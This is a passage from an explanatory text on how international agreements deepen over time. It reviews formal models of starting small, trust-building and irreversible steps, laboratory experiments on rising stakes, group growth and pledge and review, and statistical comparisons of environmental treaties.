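Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states that must agree on a common pollution limit. State 1 wants the strictest limit and state 11 the loosest. If all eleven join and decide by simple majority, they will settle on the limit state 6 prefers, because it is in the middle. If only the first five join, they will choose the stricter limit state 3 prefers.

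New members might then vote to loosen the terms. The founders can reduce this risk by waiting to admit a state until it accepts the existing limit, perhaps because cleaner technology has become cheaper. They can also require more than a simple majority for any change. Suppose the five founders adopt state 3's limit and then admit states 6, 7 and 8 while those states still want a looser one. Five of the eight members would now favor loosening the limit, enough to win a simple majority vote. Under the two-thirds rule used in the 1998 model, they would need six votes and would fail.

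The two-thirds rule also makes it harder to strengthen a weak agreement. If all eleven states begin with state 6's limit, they need eight votes to tighten it, but only five want to. The terms the first members choose are likely to last, which is an argument for starting with strict ones.

Downs gives examples of governments that made this choice. The states behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty went ahead without India and China. In 1997 more than a hundred countries were ready to sign a strict ban on landmines although Russia, China, India and Pakistan had refused to take part. They could have kept negotiating with those military powers, but decided that the delay would do too much harm.

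Sequential admission is a good strategy if a small, strict agreement will gain members faster than a large, weak one will become stricter. The first members must also benefit from cooperating among themselves. The landmine ban met this condition, because mines were a serious problem in many of the countries that signed. By contrast, developing countries would achieve very little by agreeing among themselves not to research missile defences. States left out at the beginning may also resent an institution they had no part in designing and refuse to join later.

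Gilligan's main objection is that the trade-off between breadth and depth applies only if all members must follow the same policy. In his model, states can negotiate a different duty for each member. If two countries are willing to cut pollution by 50 per cent and a third by only 5 per cent, they can write all three figures into one treaty. Leaving out the third country would lose its small contribution without making the others do more. He notes that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) admitted some of the world's most protectionist countries early on, including India. His argument is persuasive where duties can differ, but it does not apply to rules that must be the same for everyone, such as a flat ban.

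Some evidence suggests that growth in membership weakens agreements. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* estimates that GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade between members most when they had the fewest members. The effect shrank as more countries joined and eventually became statistically insignificant. However, this is an imperfect test of sequential admission because GATT did not screen all new members carefully. Gilligan notes that it gave former colonies of its members easy entry.

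### What can change the incentives

Initial incentives fix the depth of an agreement only while those incentives last. With the invented payoffs in the table, two years of punishment can support a tariff cut of up to about 6 per cent. If some outside change halved the gain from cheating, the same punishment could support a cut of up to about 12 per cent. If governments instead became less patient, and the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.90, the deepest cut that an endless punishment could support would shrink from about 37 per cent to about 24 per cent.

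Downs and colleagues concede that outside changes, such as new technology, have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. They object, however, that governments know little about how to produce such changes deliberately, whereas governments know at least something about penalties. The changes also do not always help. In 1996, Downs and colleagues thought that nuclear weapons had become relatively cheaper and that this was weakening efforts to stop their spread.

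The managerial school replies that an agreement can itself change incentives. Chayes and Chayes argue that negotiations can alter what a government thinks its interests are. In the version of their essay reprinted in *International Law and International Relations*, they also argue that a commitment "changes the calculus" later, because other states now expect the government to keep it. They defend loose agreements for the same reason, arguing that what critics dismiss as the lowest common denominator may be the start of more serious attention to a problem.

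A state could have more to lose from cheating once other states expect it to comply, and regular inspections could make cheating harder to hide. Members may also spend money they cannot recover. A shipowner who has paid $5 million for separate ballast tanks does not get the money back by breaking the rule, so the owner has less to gain from cheating than before paying for them. The enforcement school's own model allows for all these effects, since they change the payoffs on which its limit depends.

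But the tank rule was demanding. A treaty that asks for no change in behaviour gives nobody a reason to buy new equipment, so it cannot lower the cost of stricter rules in this way. It can lead to deeper cooperation only through the reports, research and expectations it produces. These are most likely to matter if governments lack information that would change their decisions. Governments rarely know for certain whether their partners intend to cheat, and the tariff model leaves out that uncertainty.

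## Formal models of cooperation that starts small

Game theorists use games of incomplete information to study the uncertainty that the tariff model leaves out. In these games, each player knows its own preferences but has to guess the other's. In the simplest versions, a trustworthy state wants to cooperate if its partner does, while an untrustworthy state would rather exploit its partner. Two trustworthy states may fail to cooperate because neither can tell whether the other is trustworthy. A modest first agreement might help by testing this, even if it changes nobody's preferences.

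### Learning whom to trust

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long partnership in which the partners jointly choose how much is at stake at each moment, and each decides alone whether to cooperate or betray the other. Low stakes at the start limit what a trustworthy partner can lose. They also force an untrustworthy partner to choose between cheating now for a small gain and waiting to cheat for a larger one. If it cheats early, the other partner finds out while the stakes are still low. Otherwise, the partners raise the stakes.

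The summary of a research grant on the subject, listed in the Grantome database, gives arms reductions and troop withdrawals as examples. Countries usually proceed in phases and rarely agree to make huge cuts quickly, because a country that made them would face disaster if the other cheated.

How quickly the partners learn whether they can trust each other depends on whether they can change their schedule. Watson's later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), studies the schedules that serve the partners best, given what each privately knows. Under these schedules the partners generally start small, untrustworthy ones soon reveal themselves, and two trustworthy partners can come to cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. The 1999 paper adds a strict condition on renegotiation, roughly that the partners must never want to change the schedule as they go. The partners still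 start small, but untrustworthy ones take longer to reveal themselves. Governments can usually renegotiate a schedule, so the 1999 model is probably closer to real diplomacy.

A small trial can also show whether a partner is able to keep its promises. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson 1999) studies buyers who place a small order with a new supplier before they risk a large one. This kind of learning fits the managerial school's emphasis on weak capacity as a cause of noncompliance.

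Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asks how a state can prove that it is trustworthy when an untrustworthy state would make the same claim. The trustworthy state has to do something that an untrustworthy one would not want to copy. Kydd's central result is that this can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested the model in a laboratory, explain in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* why this condition might hold. Both kinds of state lose equally if their partner exploits them, but only the untrustworthy kind gains by exploiting others. When an untrustworthy state cooperates, it therefore gives up a gain that a trustworthy state does not want.

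Offensive realists, who believe that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that starting small helps in practice. They argue that frightened states will not dare to cooperate if doing so is risky enough to prove good intentions, and that hostile states will join in to hide their plans if it is safe. Kydd replies that there is a range of stakes between these extremes.

### How large the first step must be

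A worked example shows where that range lies. State A is known to be trustworthy, but it thinks there is only a 0.5 probability that state B is. By cooperating at full stakes, A would gain 4 points if B cooperated too and lose 6 if B exploited it. Staying out yields 0. The expected value of cooperating at full stakes is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6, or −1, so A stays out. For A to cooperate at full stakes, it would have to put the probability that B is trustworthy at 0.6 or higher.

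A can instead offer a first step of size *s*, which multiplies every payoff by *s*, so a step of 0.25 has a quarter of the full gains and losses. If B keeps this agreement, the two states can move to full stakes in a second round. If B cheats, A stops. The second round counts only 0.4 as much as the first, because it comes later and may never happen.

Suppose that only a trustworthy B would keep the first agreement. With a trustworthy B, A would gain 4*s* in the first round and another 1.6 (0.4 × 4) in the second. With an untrustworthy B, A would lose 6*s* and then stop cooperating. These outcomes average 0.8 − *s*, so the first agreement is worth the risk if *s* is at most 0.8.

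At full stakes, an untrustworthy B would gain 5 by exploiting A and 1 by cooperating. If it cheats in the first round, it gets 5*s*. If it keeps the first agreement, it gets only *s* but can cheat at full stakes in the second round, which is worth 2 (0.4 × 5). Cheating immediately is at least as good when 5*s* is at least *s* + 2, so when *s* is at least 0.5. Any step between 0.5 and 0.8 is safe enough for A to take and large enough to expose an untrustworthy B.

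If the first step is smaller, an untrustworthy B wants to comply with the first agreement so that A will trust it later. But if it always complied, A would learn nothing from its compliance and would not continue. In equilibrium, an untrustworthy B complies two times in three. Compliance then raises the probability A assigns to B being trustworthy to 0.6, at which A is indifferent between continuing and stopping.

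| Size of first step | Will A take it? | Does an untrustworthy B keep it? | A's trust in B after compliance | Does A go on to full stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Yes | Two times in three | 0.6 | Half the time |
| 0.6 | Yes | Never | 1 | Always |
| 0.9 | No | No test takes place | Still 0.5 | No |

A can still expect to gain about 0.58 from a step of 0.25, compared with 0.2 from a step of 0.6, because most untrustworthy partners keep the smaller agreement. All of the 0.58 comes from the small agreement itself, since going on to full stakes is worth nothing to A on average. A government that mainly wants the benefits of a modest agreement may therefore choose a smaller step than one that wants to find out whether it can trust its partner.

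A first step can be so small that A learns nothing from B's compliance. If A's initial trust is 0.7, A is already willing to go to full stakes, so even an untrustworthy B will comply with any first step smaller than 0.5. A's trust therefore stays at 0.7, and there is a 30% chance that B cheats when the stakes are high.

An agreement with no depth is a step of size zero, which an untrustworthy state can take without giving anything up. The SALT limits on nuclear weapons had almost no depth, so each superpower could learn little about the other's intentions from its compliance. Kydd applies the theory to Gorbachev's later concessions, which an aggressive Soviet government would have had much more reason to avoid.

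The more the second round matters, the larger the first step must be to reveal whether B is trustworthy. If the second round has a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.4, an untrustworthy B will bluff unless the first step is at least 0.75. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson similarly advise that when people play a game twice, the later stakes should be larger than the first "but not too much larger". By this standard, a very modest treaty followed by a very demanding one would be a poor test of trustworthiness.

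Kydd claims that a suitable first step exists however little the states trust each other, but in his model each state doubts the other. In the example, only A is in doubt, and the claim does not hold. If A's trust is 0.4, it will risk a step of at most 0.32, which is too small to expose an untrustworthy B. If B is equally unsure of A, an untrustworthy B that cooperates might lose 6*s*, so bluffing is less attractive. The smallest revealing step then falls to about 0.15, and a range of first steps works again.

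Even when both sides doubt each other, no single step works in the example if trust is below about 0.14. An untrustworthy state gains 5 from reaching full stakes with a trusting partner, while a trustworthy one gains only 4, so the untrustworthy state has more reason to try. Yoder and Haynes make these two gains equal in their version, and some step then always works. Kydd's result therefore depends on hostile states wanting the later agreement no more than friendly ones do, which may not be true where cheating could bring a decisive advantage.

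These models support the strategy of starting small, but not the transformational argument, because B's preferences never change in them and A only learns what they are. A change of government in B could also bring in leaders with different preferences, which A would not have tested.

### Steps that states cannot reverse

Agreements can also deepen in stages without any learning. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who know everything about each other and can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. Disarmament is roughly like this, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild once a state has destroyed them. The paper also mentions expensive pollution controls, which few owners would replace with something dirtier.

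When steps are irreversible, a state cannot go back on what it has already done, but the other state cannot punish it by withdrawing earlier cooperation either. Each state can only threaten to refuse further steps. For that threat to work, both must always have something more to offer, so neither can offer everything at once.

In the paper's numerical example, each state's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. Full cooperation is a level of 1 for both states and gives each a payoff of 0.5 in every period. If they agree to cooperate fully from the start, a state that does nothing while the other keeps its word gets 1 in every period from then on, twice what it would get by cooperating, and the other can do nothing to stop it. Both states would therefore cheat, and the agreement would fail.

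With a discount factor of 0.8, the two states do best by starting at a level of 0.4 and then moving to 0.5, 0.56 and 0.59. They reach about 0.69 after ten periods and never exceed 0.8. A state that refuses the first step gets 0.4 in every period, while one that takes it gets only 0.32 at first. But if both continue cooperating, its payoff keeps rising towards 0.48, and that prospect is just enough to keep it in the agreement.

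The states stop short of full cooperation because the last steps would add very little to their joint benefit, while each state can still avoid a substantial burden by not taking its own. More patient states get closer to full cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.95, the ceiling on cooperation is 0.95.

The two states planned this deepening from the start and could have written down every step on the first day, although an observer might mistake it for growing trust. The promise of later steps also makes the early ones possible. A modest disarmament treaty with no agreed follow-up would lack that support, because a state that failed to carry it out would have no further cuts to lose.

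Lockwood and Thomas find that a little reversibility helps because it strengthens the punishment for cheating more than it increases the gain. If the players are patient enough, any reversibility lets them reach full cooperation immediately. States that destroy weapons might therefore want to keep some other form of cooperation they can withdraw, such as trade or technical help.

In other models, the first agreement gives states more to lose if cooperation breaks down. Chisik (1998) studies trade agreements in which firms specialise, build capacity they cannot use for anything else and invest in serving a particular partner. As these sunk costs grow, a trade war would do more damage, so the countries can sustain lower and lower tariffs. Lockwood and Thomas describe related work in which early tariff cuts push workers out of protected industries and some lose the skills they used there, which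 makes a return to protection less attractive.

Firms and workers respond to the first tariff cut in ways that make deeper cuts possible, which counters the claim that initial incentives fix the depth of an agreement. But the first step usually needs some depth to have this effect, as with the ballast tanks on oil tankers.

### Why states may bargain harder over a lasting agreement

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states face two problems in turn in nearly every attempt at cooperation. They first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, and then face a repeated prisoner's dilemma over whether to keep it.

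Fearon's model has two possible agreements. Both states prefer either one to no agreement, but each does better under a different one. They bargain by holding out until one gives way, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. Once they agree, they enforce the terms with the grim strategy.

States that care a lot about the future can more easily enforce an agreement, as in the tariff model. But better terms, which would last for years, are also worth more to them, and a year's delay matters less. Both sides therefore hold out longer on average.

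In one of Fearon's examples, each state's yearly payoff is −5 without an agreement, 0 under the agreement that is worse for it and 1 under the better one. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the average delay in the slowest equilibrium is one year, and the states have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within that time. With a rate of 5 per cent, the average delay is two years and the chance of agreement in the first year is 39 per cent.

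World trade talks seem to fit this account. In 1967, negotiators made the main concessions of the Kennedy Round just before the US government's authority to negotiate ran out. During the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass three times as each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that they bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them. He acknowledges that complexity and domestic politics also slow negotiations, and these examples cannot show how much each cause contributed.

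In the model, states agree sooner when the possible terms differ less and when they expect the benefits of cooperation to last for only a limited time. Negotiators might therefore save time with a modest first agreement that soon expires. They lose this advantage if everyone expects that agreement to shape later ones. A voting rule or a baseline year may impose no burden now but matter greatly once strict limits depend on it, so governments have good reason to fight over it from the start.

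Fearon also gives a less hopeful explanation of vague first agreements. If states expect that they could not monitor or enforce any serious deal, they have little reason to bargain seriously. They may instead discuss how to make monitoring possible, make vague commitments for political purposes, or in some cases sign a framework agreement to organise further talks. A framework may thus indicate that its members saw no enforceable deal within reach. Whether a deeper agreement follows would then depend on whether monitoring improves.

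The delay result depends heavily on the assumption that only two agreements are possible. Real negotiators can often choose a compromise between the two. If they can make any offer and know each other's preferences, bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. When preferences are private, Fearon finds that the theory can predict either immediate agreement or delay. Delay can occur because a state may reject a fair compromise to show that it can manage without one.

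This also puts Fearon's kind of signalling in conflict with Kydd's. A state has reason to accept a risky agreement promptly if it wants others to trust it, but to stall if it wants better terms. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) treats these as distinct situations with different barriers to cooperative signals. In a real negotiation, a government may be in both at once, and its partners cannot easily tell whether it is stalling because it is hostile or to get a better deal.

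### Short agreements and the incentive to invest

Bård Harstad, an economist who studies climate agreements, has found a drawback to the short agreements that Fearon's model seems to support. In Harstad's (2024) model, from *On International Cooperation*, countries decide both how much to emit and how much to invest in green technology. A treaty limits their emissions but leaves investment to them.

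When countries renegotiate, one that has already built wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter limit. Suppose a wind farm costs 10 and would save the country 14 under the present treaty. If the country expects that building the farm will lead to a tighter limit that costs it 6, the farm brings only 8 and is not worth building. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Harstad finds that countries may cut their investment so much that a series of short agreements leaves them worse off than no agreement.

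Longer agreements reduce the problem because countries have time to benefit from what they build before they renegotiate the terms. But nobody knows what the right limits will be several decades from now, so the best length is a compromise. This makes starting shallow harder, because announcing that stricter terms will follow in a few years could itself discourage countries from preparing for them. Negotiators could reduce the damage by credibly promising that early investment will not count against anyone in the next round, for example by calculating all future limits from a year before the first agreement.

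Harstad and Chisik reach different conclusions about investment because it affects the next negotiation differently in their models. In Chisik's trade model, firms on both sides invest in the relationship, so both countries have more to lose if it ends. In Harstad's, a country that invests will accept a less generous offer, which weakens its bargaining position. Harstad notes that green technology, such as a wind farm, can still make an agreement easier to enforce because it makes a country less tempted to break its agreed limits.

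One advantage of short agreements in Harstad's model is that they can help recruit members. A large coalition will choose a long agreement, but a small one may prefer a short agreement in the hope that others will join next time. A country that stays out therefore risks leaving everyone, itself included, with a short agreement and little investment. This makes free riding less attractive, so the coalition can be larger than it would be without the hold-up problem.

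Shallow terms can also attract members, a result that Harstad summarises as "modesty may pay". Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements Under Partial Cooperation*, extend this idea by asking how long such agreements last. In their model, each member maximises its own welfare plus a fraction of the other members' welfare. A member considers only its own welfare if the fraction is zero, and gives all members' welfare equal weight if it is one. Countries can join or leave at any time.

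When the fraction is low, membership costs little and many countries join. These broad, shallow agreements are short-lived because members stop contributing sooner than would be best for the world. Agreements that demand more have fewer members but last longer. Even so, Colombo and colleagues find that broad, shallow agreements produce more welfare over their lifetime.

That finding is a serious argument for modest terms, but it does not support the prediction that they become stricter, because the fraction is part of the treaty's design and never rises. Membership can grow, but only when the model has a fixed end date. Even this growth is uncertain, since Colombo and colleagues cite a 2007 model by Rubio and Ulph in which membership shrinks as pollution builds up.

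In a model by Kovác and Schmidt, countries that fail to reach a long-term agreement can negotiate again later. Delay reduces their payoffs, but the chance of a better agreement next time can lead a large coalition to form and achieve substantial gains. The countries benefit from being able to try again without first signing a weak treaty.

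## Laboratory experiments on starting small

The formal models assume that players reason carefully about what others will do. Experimenters can test how real people behave in similar games. They can also randomly assign groups to start small, which avoids the selection problem because the groups don't choose their own starting terms.

Most of the experiments use either a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, players hold back only if they doubt that the others will cooperate, so reassurance may be enough, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma even a player who expects the others to cooperate has a reason to cheat.

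### Raising the stakes slowly

In *One Step at a Time*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested rising stakes in a coordination game with 256 people in Beijing, most of them students. They randomly assigned players to groups of four and gave each player 20 points per period. A player could give a fixed stake to a common pool or keep it. If all four gave, each got twice the stake back. If anyone kept their stake, those who had given lost theirs. With a stake of 14, a player finished the period with 34 points if everyone gave, 20 if the player kept the stake, and 6 if the player gave and someone else did not.

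Players could not talk to each other and did not know the later stakes. After each period they learned only whether all four had given. Each group played 12 periods. The stakes followed different schedules across groups for the first six, but all groups faced the full stake, usually 14 points, for the last six.

| Stakes in periods 1 to 6 | Groups that succeeded in period 7 | Groups that succeeded in period 12 |
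|---|---|---|
| Full stake throughout | 3 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| 2 points throughout, then a jump | 6 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Rising from 2 to 12 points | 12 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

Ye and colleagues also ran ten groups that played for the full stake throughout but received a larger fee for taking part. These groups did not do significantly better, in the statistical sense, than the others that started high, so the gradual groups probably did not succeed just because they had more money by period 7. The advantage of rising stakes over starting high is statistically strong, but the advantage over a sudden jump is less certain. Chance alone would produce an average gap at least that large over the last six periods about 6 per cent of the time.

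Whatever the stake, a player who cares only about average winnings should give if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that all three others will. Yet more than 90 per cent of players gave in the first period when the stake was 2 points, and only about 60 per cent did when it was 14. A group succeeds only if all four players give, so it would succeed about 66 per cent of the time if each player gave with a probability of 0.9, but only 13 per cent of the time if the probability were 0.6.

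Groups that failed in one period rarely succeeded in the next, even when the stakes were low. About 70 per cent of the groups that started at 2 points succeeded throughout the first six periods. The gradual schedule mainly helped those groups keep succeeding as the stakes rose, and did little for groups that had failed at the start. When the stake jumped straight from 2 points to the full amount, fewer than half of the groups that had been succeeding continued to succeed. A framework convention with no limits followed by a strict protocol looks more like that jump than like the gradual schedule.

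After the 12 periods, Ye and colleagues mixed the players into new groups, all playing at the full stake. In the first period, 86 per cent of those from gradual groups gave, compared with 74 per cent of the others. The difference disappeared in the next period, after players had seen how their new partners behaved. In a small follow-up with 24 students, players' beliefs about the rest of their group predicted whether they gave. Success seems to have changed what players expected from others, as in the models of learning whom to trust. Ye and colleagues found no sign of a change in what players want, which the transformational argument requires.

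Gradual change may be less useful once cooperation has broken down. Ye and colleagues cite an experiment by Offerman and van der Veen that used a subsidy to try to revive contributions after an initial failure. When the final subsidy was substantial, introducing it all at once worked better than phasing it in.

### Adding members slowly

For sequential admission to succeed, a group that works well while small must continue to do so as it grows. Weber (2006) tested this in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* with a coordination game in which each player chooses a number from 1 to 7. A player's payoff depends on their own number and the lowest number in the group. If everyone chooses 7, each player earns $0.90, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.30. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 loses $0.30. In earlier experiments, 86 per cent of pairs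 were coordinating on 7 by the fifth period, but no group of six or more had a lowest choice above 3.

Weber ran five sessions with 12 players from the start, and the lowest choice fell to 1 in all of them. In 12 other sessions, two students played for several periods while the rest waited. The others then joined, almost always one at a time, until all 12 were playing.

In nine of these sessions, newcomers knew the results of every earlier period. Three of the nine groups were still at 7 when they reached full size, and two more stayed at 3 or above for at least two periods. The other four had fallen to 1 by their fourth period at full size. In the remaining three sessions, newcomers knew nothing about the earlier results, and every group had fallen to 1 by the time it had eight members.

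The evidence for slow growth is only moderate because there were so few sessions. When Weber treats each session as one observation, the difference between the informed groups and those that started with 12 players has a one-tailed p-value of about 0.1. The failure of all three uninformed groups suggests that new members need to see a record of good behaviour. A treaty could provide that record through published reports and inspections.

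Weber notes that this game lacks the incentive problem of the prisoner's dilemma. The order in which students joined also did not depend on how willing they were to cooperate. In a treaty that admits members in sequence, the later members are those that were reluctant at first, so admitting them could be harder than adding another student to the game.

People may also misjudge how fast a group can grow. In a related experiment by Weber, four players acted as managers and decided when to add members. All four expanded too quickly at first, and the lowest choice in their groups fell. Two started again more slowly and built groups of 12 with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

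Weber's players could not leave, whereas states can usually withdraw from a treaty. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), Yang, Xu and colleagues let groups merge and members exit in a game where larger groups could earn more. Large, efficient groups came to dominate in most of their experimental communities, and players who at first doubted the others eventually followed the group's norm. This result is encouraging for sequential admission, but again only where members have nothing to gain by cheating.

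### When players can gain by cheating

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested starting small in a prisoner's dilemma. Pairs of students played two rounds, with 10 tokens at stake in total. In each round, a player either kept the tokens at stake or passed them to the partner, who received three times as many. With 4 tokens at stake, each player got 12 if both passed them on, and 4 if neither did. If only one passed them on, that player got nothing and the other got 16.

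A computer split the ten tokens between the rounds at random. The 110 students each played 20 of these games, with a new partner every time. Pairs earned most when about a third of the tokens were at stake in the first round and two-thirds in the second. Moving tokens to the second round makes early cooperation less risky, but a selfish player also gives up less by feigning goodwill and gains more by cheating later.

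Governments choose their own terms, so it matters whether players discover this schedule for themselves. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, asked both partners to propose a split and had the computer use one of the two proposals. At first, only 36 per cent of players tended to propose a smaller first round. By the end of 20 games, 54 per cent did. In a separate session of 40 games, the share rose from 45 to 64 per cent. The most profitable split was almost the same as in the earlier experiment, but players moved towards it slowly.

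Pairs with a fairly even split also earned 19 per cent more in the last ten games if a player had proposed the split than if the computer had drawn it. One reason may be that cooperative people tend to propose such splits. Another is that the partner can learn something about the proposer from the proposal. In the last ten games, players who could tell that their partner also wanted a fairly even split were more likely to cooperate in the first round. A government's proposals may similarly reveal something about its intentions before it acts.

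Even so, players rarely came close to full cooperation. In the last ten games, the average pair earned about 24 tokens when the computer drew the split and 27 when the players proposed it. A pair would have earned 20 by never cooperating and 60 by always cooperating. Ye and colleagues note that cooperation was low in Andreoni and Samuelson's high-stakes rounds, and suggest that their own players did better because they could not free ride. The benefits of starting small therefore only partly carry over to the prisoner's dilemma.

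*More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) studied a similar dilemma with 368 people in groups of four. Each player received 100 units in each of five rounds. Every unit a player contributed paid half a unit to each member of the group, so the group received two units but the contributor lost half a unit.

Some groups had to follow a ratchet rule, under which nobody could contribute less than in the previous round. The Paris climate agreement has a similar provision. Gallier and colleagues also varied how often players decided. Some decided once per round, while others decided five times per round and could add a little each time.

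| Rule | Average contribution in round 1 | In round 5 | Over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision, no ratchet | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| One decision, ratchet | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Five decisions, no ratchet | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
| Five decisions, ratchet | 47.1 | 68.1 | 58.4 |

The ratchet made contributions rise from round to round, but players started much lower because they could not cut back if others exploited them. These effects roughly cancelled out. By the last round, however, groups with the ratchet were contributing more than those without it, so the ratchet might have done better in a longer game. But players who expected a longer game might have started even lower.

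Making five decisions per round nearly doubled contributions, with or without the ratchet. Among players who decided once per round without a ratchet, those who had contributed more than the rest of their group cut their next contribution by 17 units on average, while those who had contributed less raised theirs by only 6. Large gaps between players therefore reduce cooperation, and small steps keep the gaps small. Players could not take back what they had contributed earlier in a round, so each round resembled the series of small irreversible steps in Lockwood and Thomas's model.

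*Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment closest to a shallow first treaty, which had a less hopeful result. Some groups began with an easier problem, in which more of the benefit of contributing went to the contributor, as when a country cuts a pollutant that harms its own people as well as the climate. Starting with the easier problem did not build more trust, and it led to less cooperation in the second stage, when cooperation became harder.

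This fits the signalling models, in which a step reveals little if a selfish player loses nothing by taking it. The early steps in Ye and colleagues' game were small, but a player who took one still had to rely on the others. A shallow agreement is closer to the easy problem in Cherry and colleagues' experiment.

### Pledge and review

Under pledge and review, each government announces what it plans to do, and others then assess its pledge or its performance. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether such a review raises contributions or only pledges. The players were 195 students at a German university, in groups of five. Each player had five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group.

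A group that contributed 50 chips or fewer was certain to suffer a "catastrophe" that cost every member €20. Above 50, each extra chip reduced the chance of this by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player. Contributing a red chip therefore cost a player €1 and returned €0.45 to that player and €2.25 to the whole group, including the contributor. The group earned the most if everyone contributed all their chips, but each player earned the most by keeping their own.

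Groups chose a collective target, then players made individual pledges and contributed in two stages. The target and pledges were not binding. In some groups, players graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 (best) to 6, after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end.

With or without a review, average pledges were lower than the targets, and average contributions were lower than the pledges. Reviews led to higher pledges, and to significantly higher targets when the review came after the pledges or at the end. The effect on contributions was smaller and less certain. The review at the end had the largest effect on contributions, which were 19 per cent higher than in groups without a review. That difference was not quite statistically significant, but it would reduce the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent.

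The grades suggest that players cared more about actions than words. When players graded each other between the two contribution stages, they based the grades on what each player had contributed so far, not on what the player had pledged. At the end, players who had pledged more got worse grades for the same contributions.

The groups that did well also contributed more early on. In the 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips, players gave an average of 12.6 chips in the first stage, and only one player in all those groups gave five or fewer. In the six groups that contributed 50 or fewer, the average was 5.8 chips, and between one and two players per group gave five or fewer. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that free riders also led more cooperative players to hold back in the second stage.

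Each group went through this process only once for real money, after three practice rounds, so the experiment tests whether an expected or completed review changes behaviour within one cycle, but not whether states would raise their pledges over several cycles. Cherry and colleagues did use two stages, and they too found that pledge and review did not significantly increase cooperation by itself, but it did offset the harm from starting with the easier problem.

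In *Making and breaking promises*, Koch and Lange (2026) added uncertainty about the cost of keeping a pledge. Without a review, this uncertainty made players pledge cautiously. A review raised their pledges but did not necessarily increase their contributions.

Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, found a clearer benefit. In their experiment, pledges took effect only if every member of the group approved them. This made groups more efficient in all the settings they tested. They suggest that people willing to cooperate if others do can use the process to test their partners without risk. Barrett and Dannenberg's players had no such protection, since anyone could make a generous pledge and then ignore it. The contrast suggests that review works better when pledges become binding once everyone accepts them. But a treaty would then need a way to ensure that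 governments carried out what they had approved.

### From students to governments

These experiments are more useful for comparing rules than for predicting how much governments will cooperate. Ye and colleagues assigned players to treatments at random, so they can attribute the gradual groups' extra success to the schedule of stakes. This does not show that two-thirds of gradual treaties would succeed. The players in Beijing earned about $3 each, those in Gallier and colleagues' study averaged €13, and neither group answered to voters, industries or legislatures.

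Some differences between the experiments and real treaties probably make cooperation harder for governments. Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew exactly what everyone had contributed, while states often cannot observe each other's contributions so well. Most treaties also have many more members than the experimental groups of four or five, and the temptation to free ride generally increases with group size. Other differences probably make cooperation easier. Governments know one another, talk constantly and can link one issue to another, whereas the students were anonymous and, in Ye and colleagues' experiment, could not communicate.

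The games also last about an hour and have fixed payoffs. Players can't develop a cheaper technology, discover that the problem is worse than they thought, or build an industry that would benefit from stricter rules. The experiments can therefore test whether early cooperation builds trust, but not whether a first treaty leads to deeper cooperation in these other ways. Poor laboratory results are weaker evidence against a treaty that pays for research than against one that relies on trust alone.

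In most of the games, the experimenter sets the stakes. Ye and colleagues raised the stake on schedule whether or not a group had succeeded, and players could only decide whether to contribute. Governments, however, must agree to higher stakes before they take effect, and any that expect to lose from stricter terms can refuse.

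## Statistical comparisons of treaties

Unlike the players in these experiments, governments choose which agreements to join and how demanding to make them. Comparisons of real treaties show what states do when the stakes are high, but they have a selection problem that random assignment avoids. Deep and shallow agreements tend to differ in their members, subjects and ages, and any of these differences could explain why one does better than another.

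### Fifty environmental agreements

Downs reports the most direct comparison of the rival strategies. He and two colleagues studied fifty multilateral agreements from a UN register of environmental treaties, all in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five used phrases such as "appropriate action", which were too vague to classify. The other ten provided for specific sanctions, a procedure for imposing them, fines or enforcement through domestic law.

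The researchers scored each agreement on enforcement and depth. To score depth, they compared members' behavior at signing with recent published accounts of what the agreement had changed. Agreements that scored higher on depth also tended to score higher on enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74.

Downs concludes that states want penalties before they accept deep commitments. But the depth scores record how much behaviour changed, not how much the agreement required. A demanding treaty that its members ignored would count as shallow. If it also had weak enforcement, as many ambitious fisheries agreements did, it would strengthen the correlation. The correlation of 0.74 could therefore arise because states attach penalties to demanding terms, or because penalties make states carry them out. Both explanations favour the enforcement school. A third, less favourable explanation is that governments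 that care a lot about a problem accept penalties and also change their behaviour, and would have changed it without the penalties.

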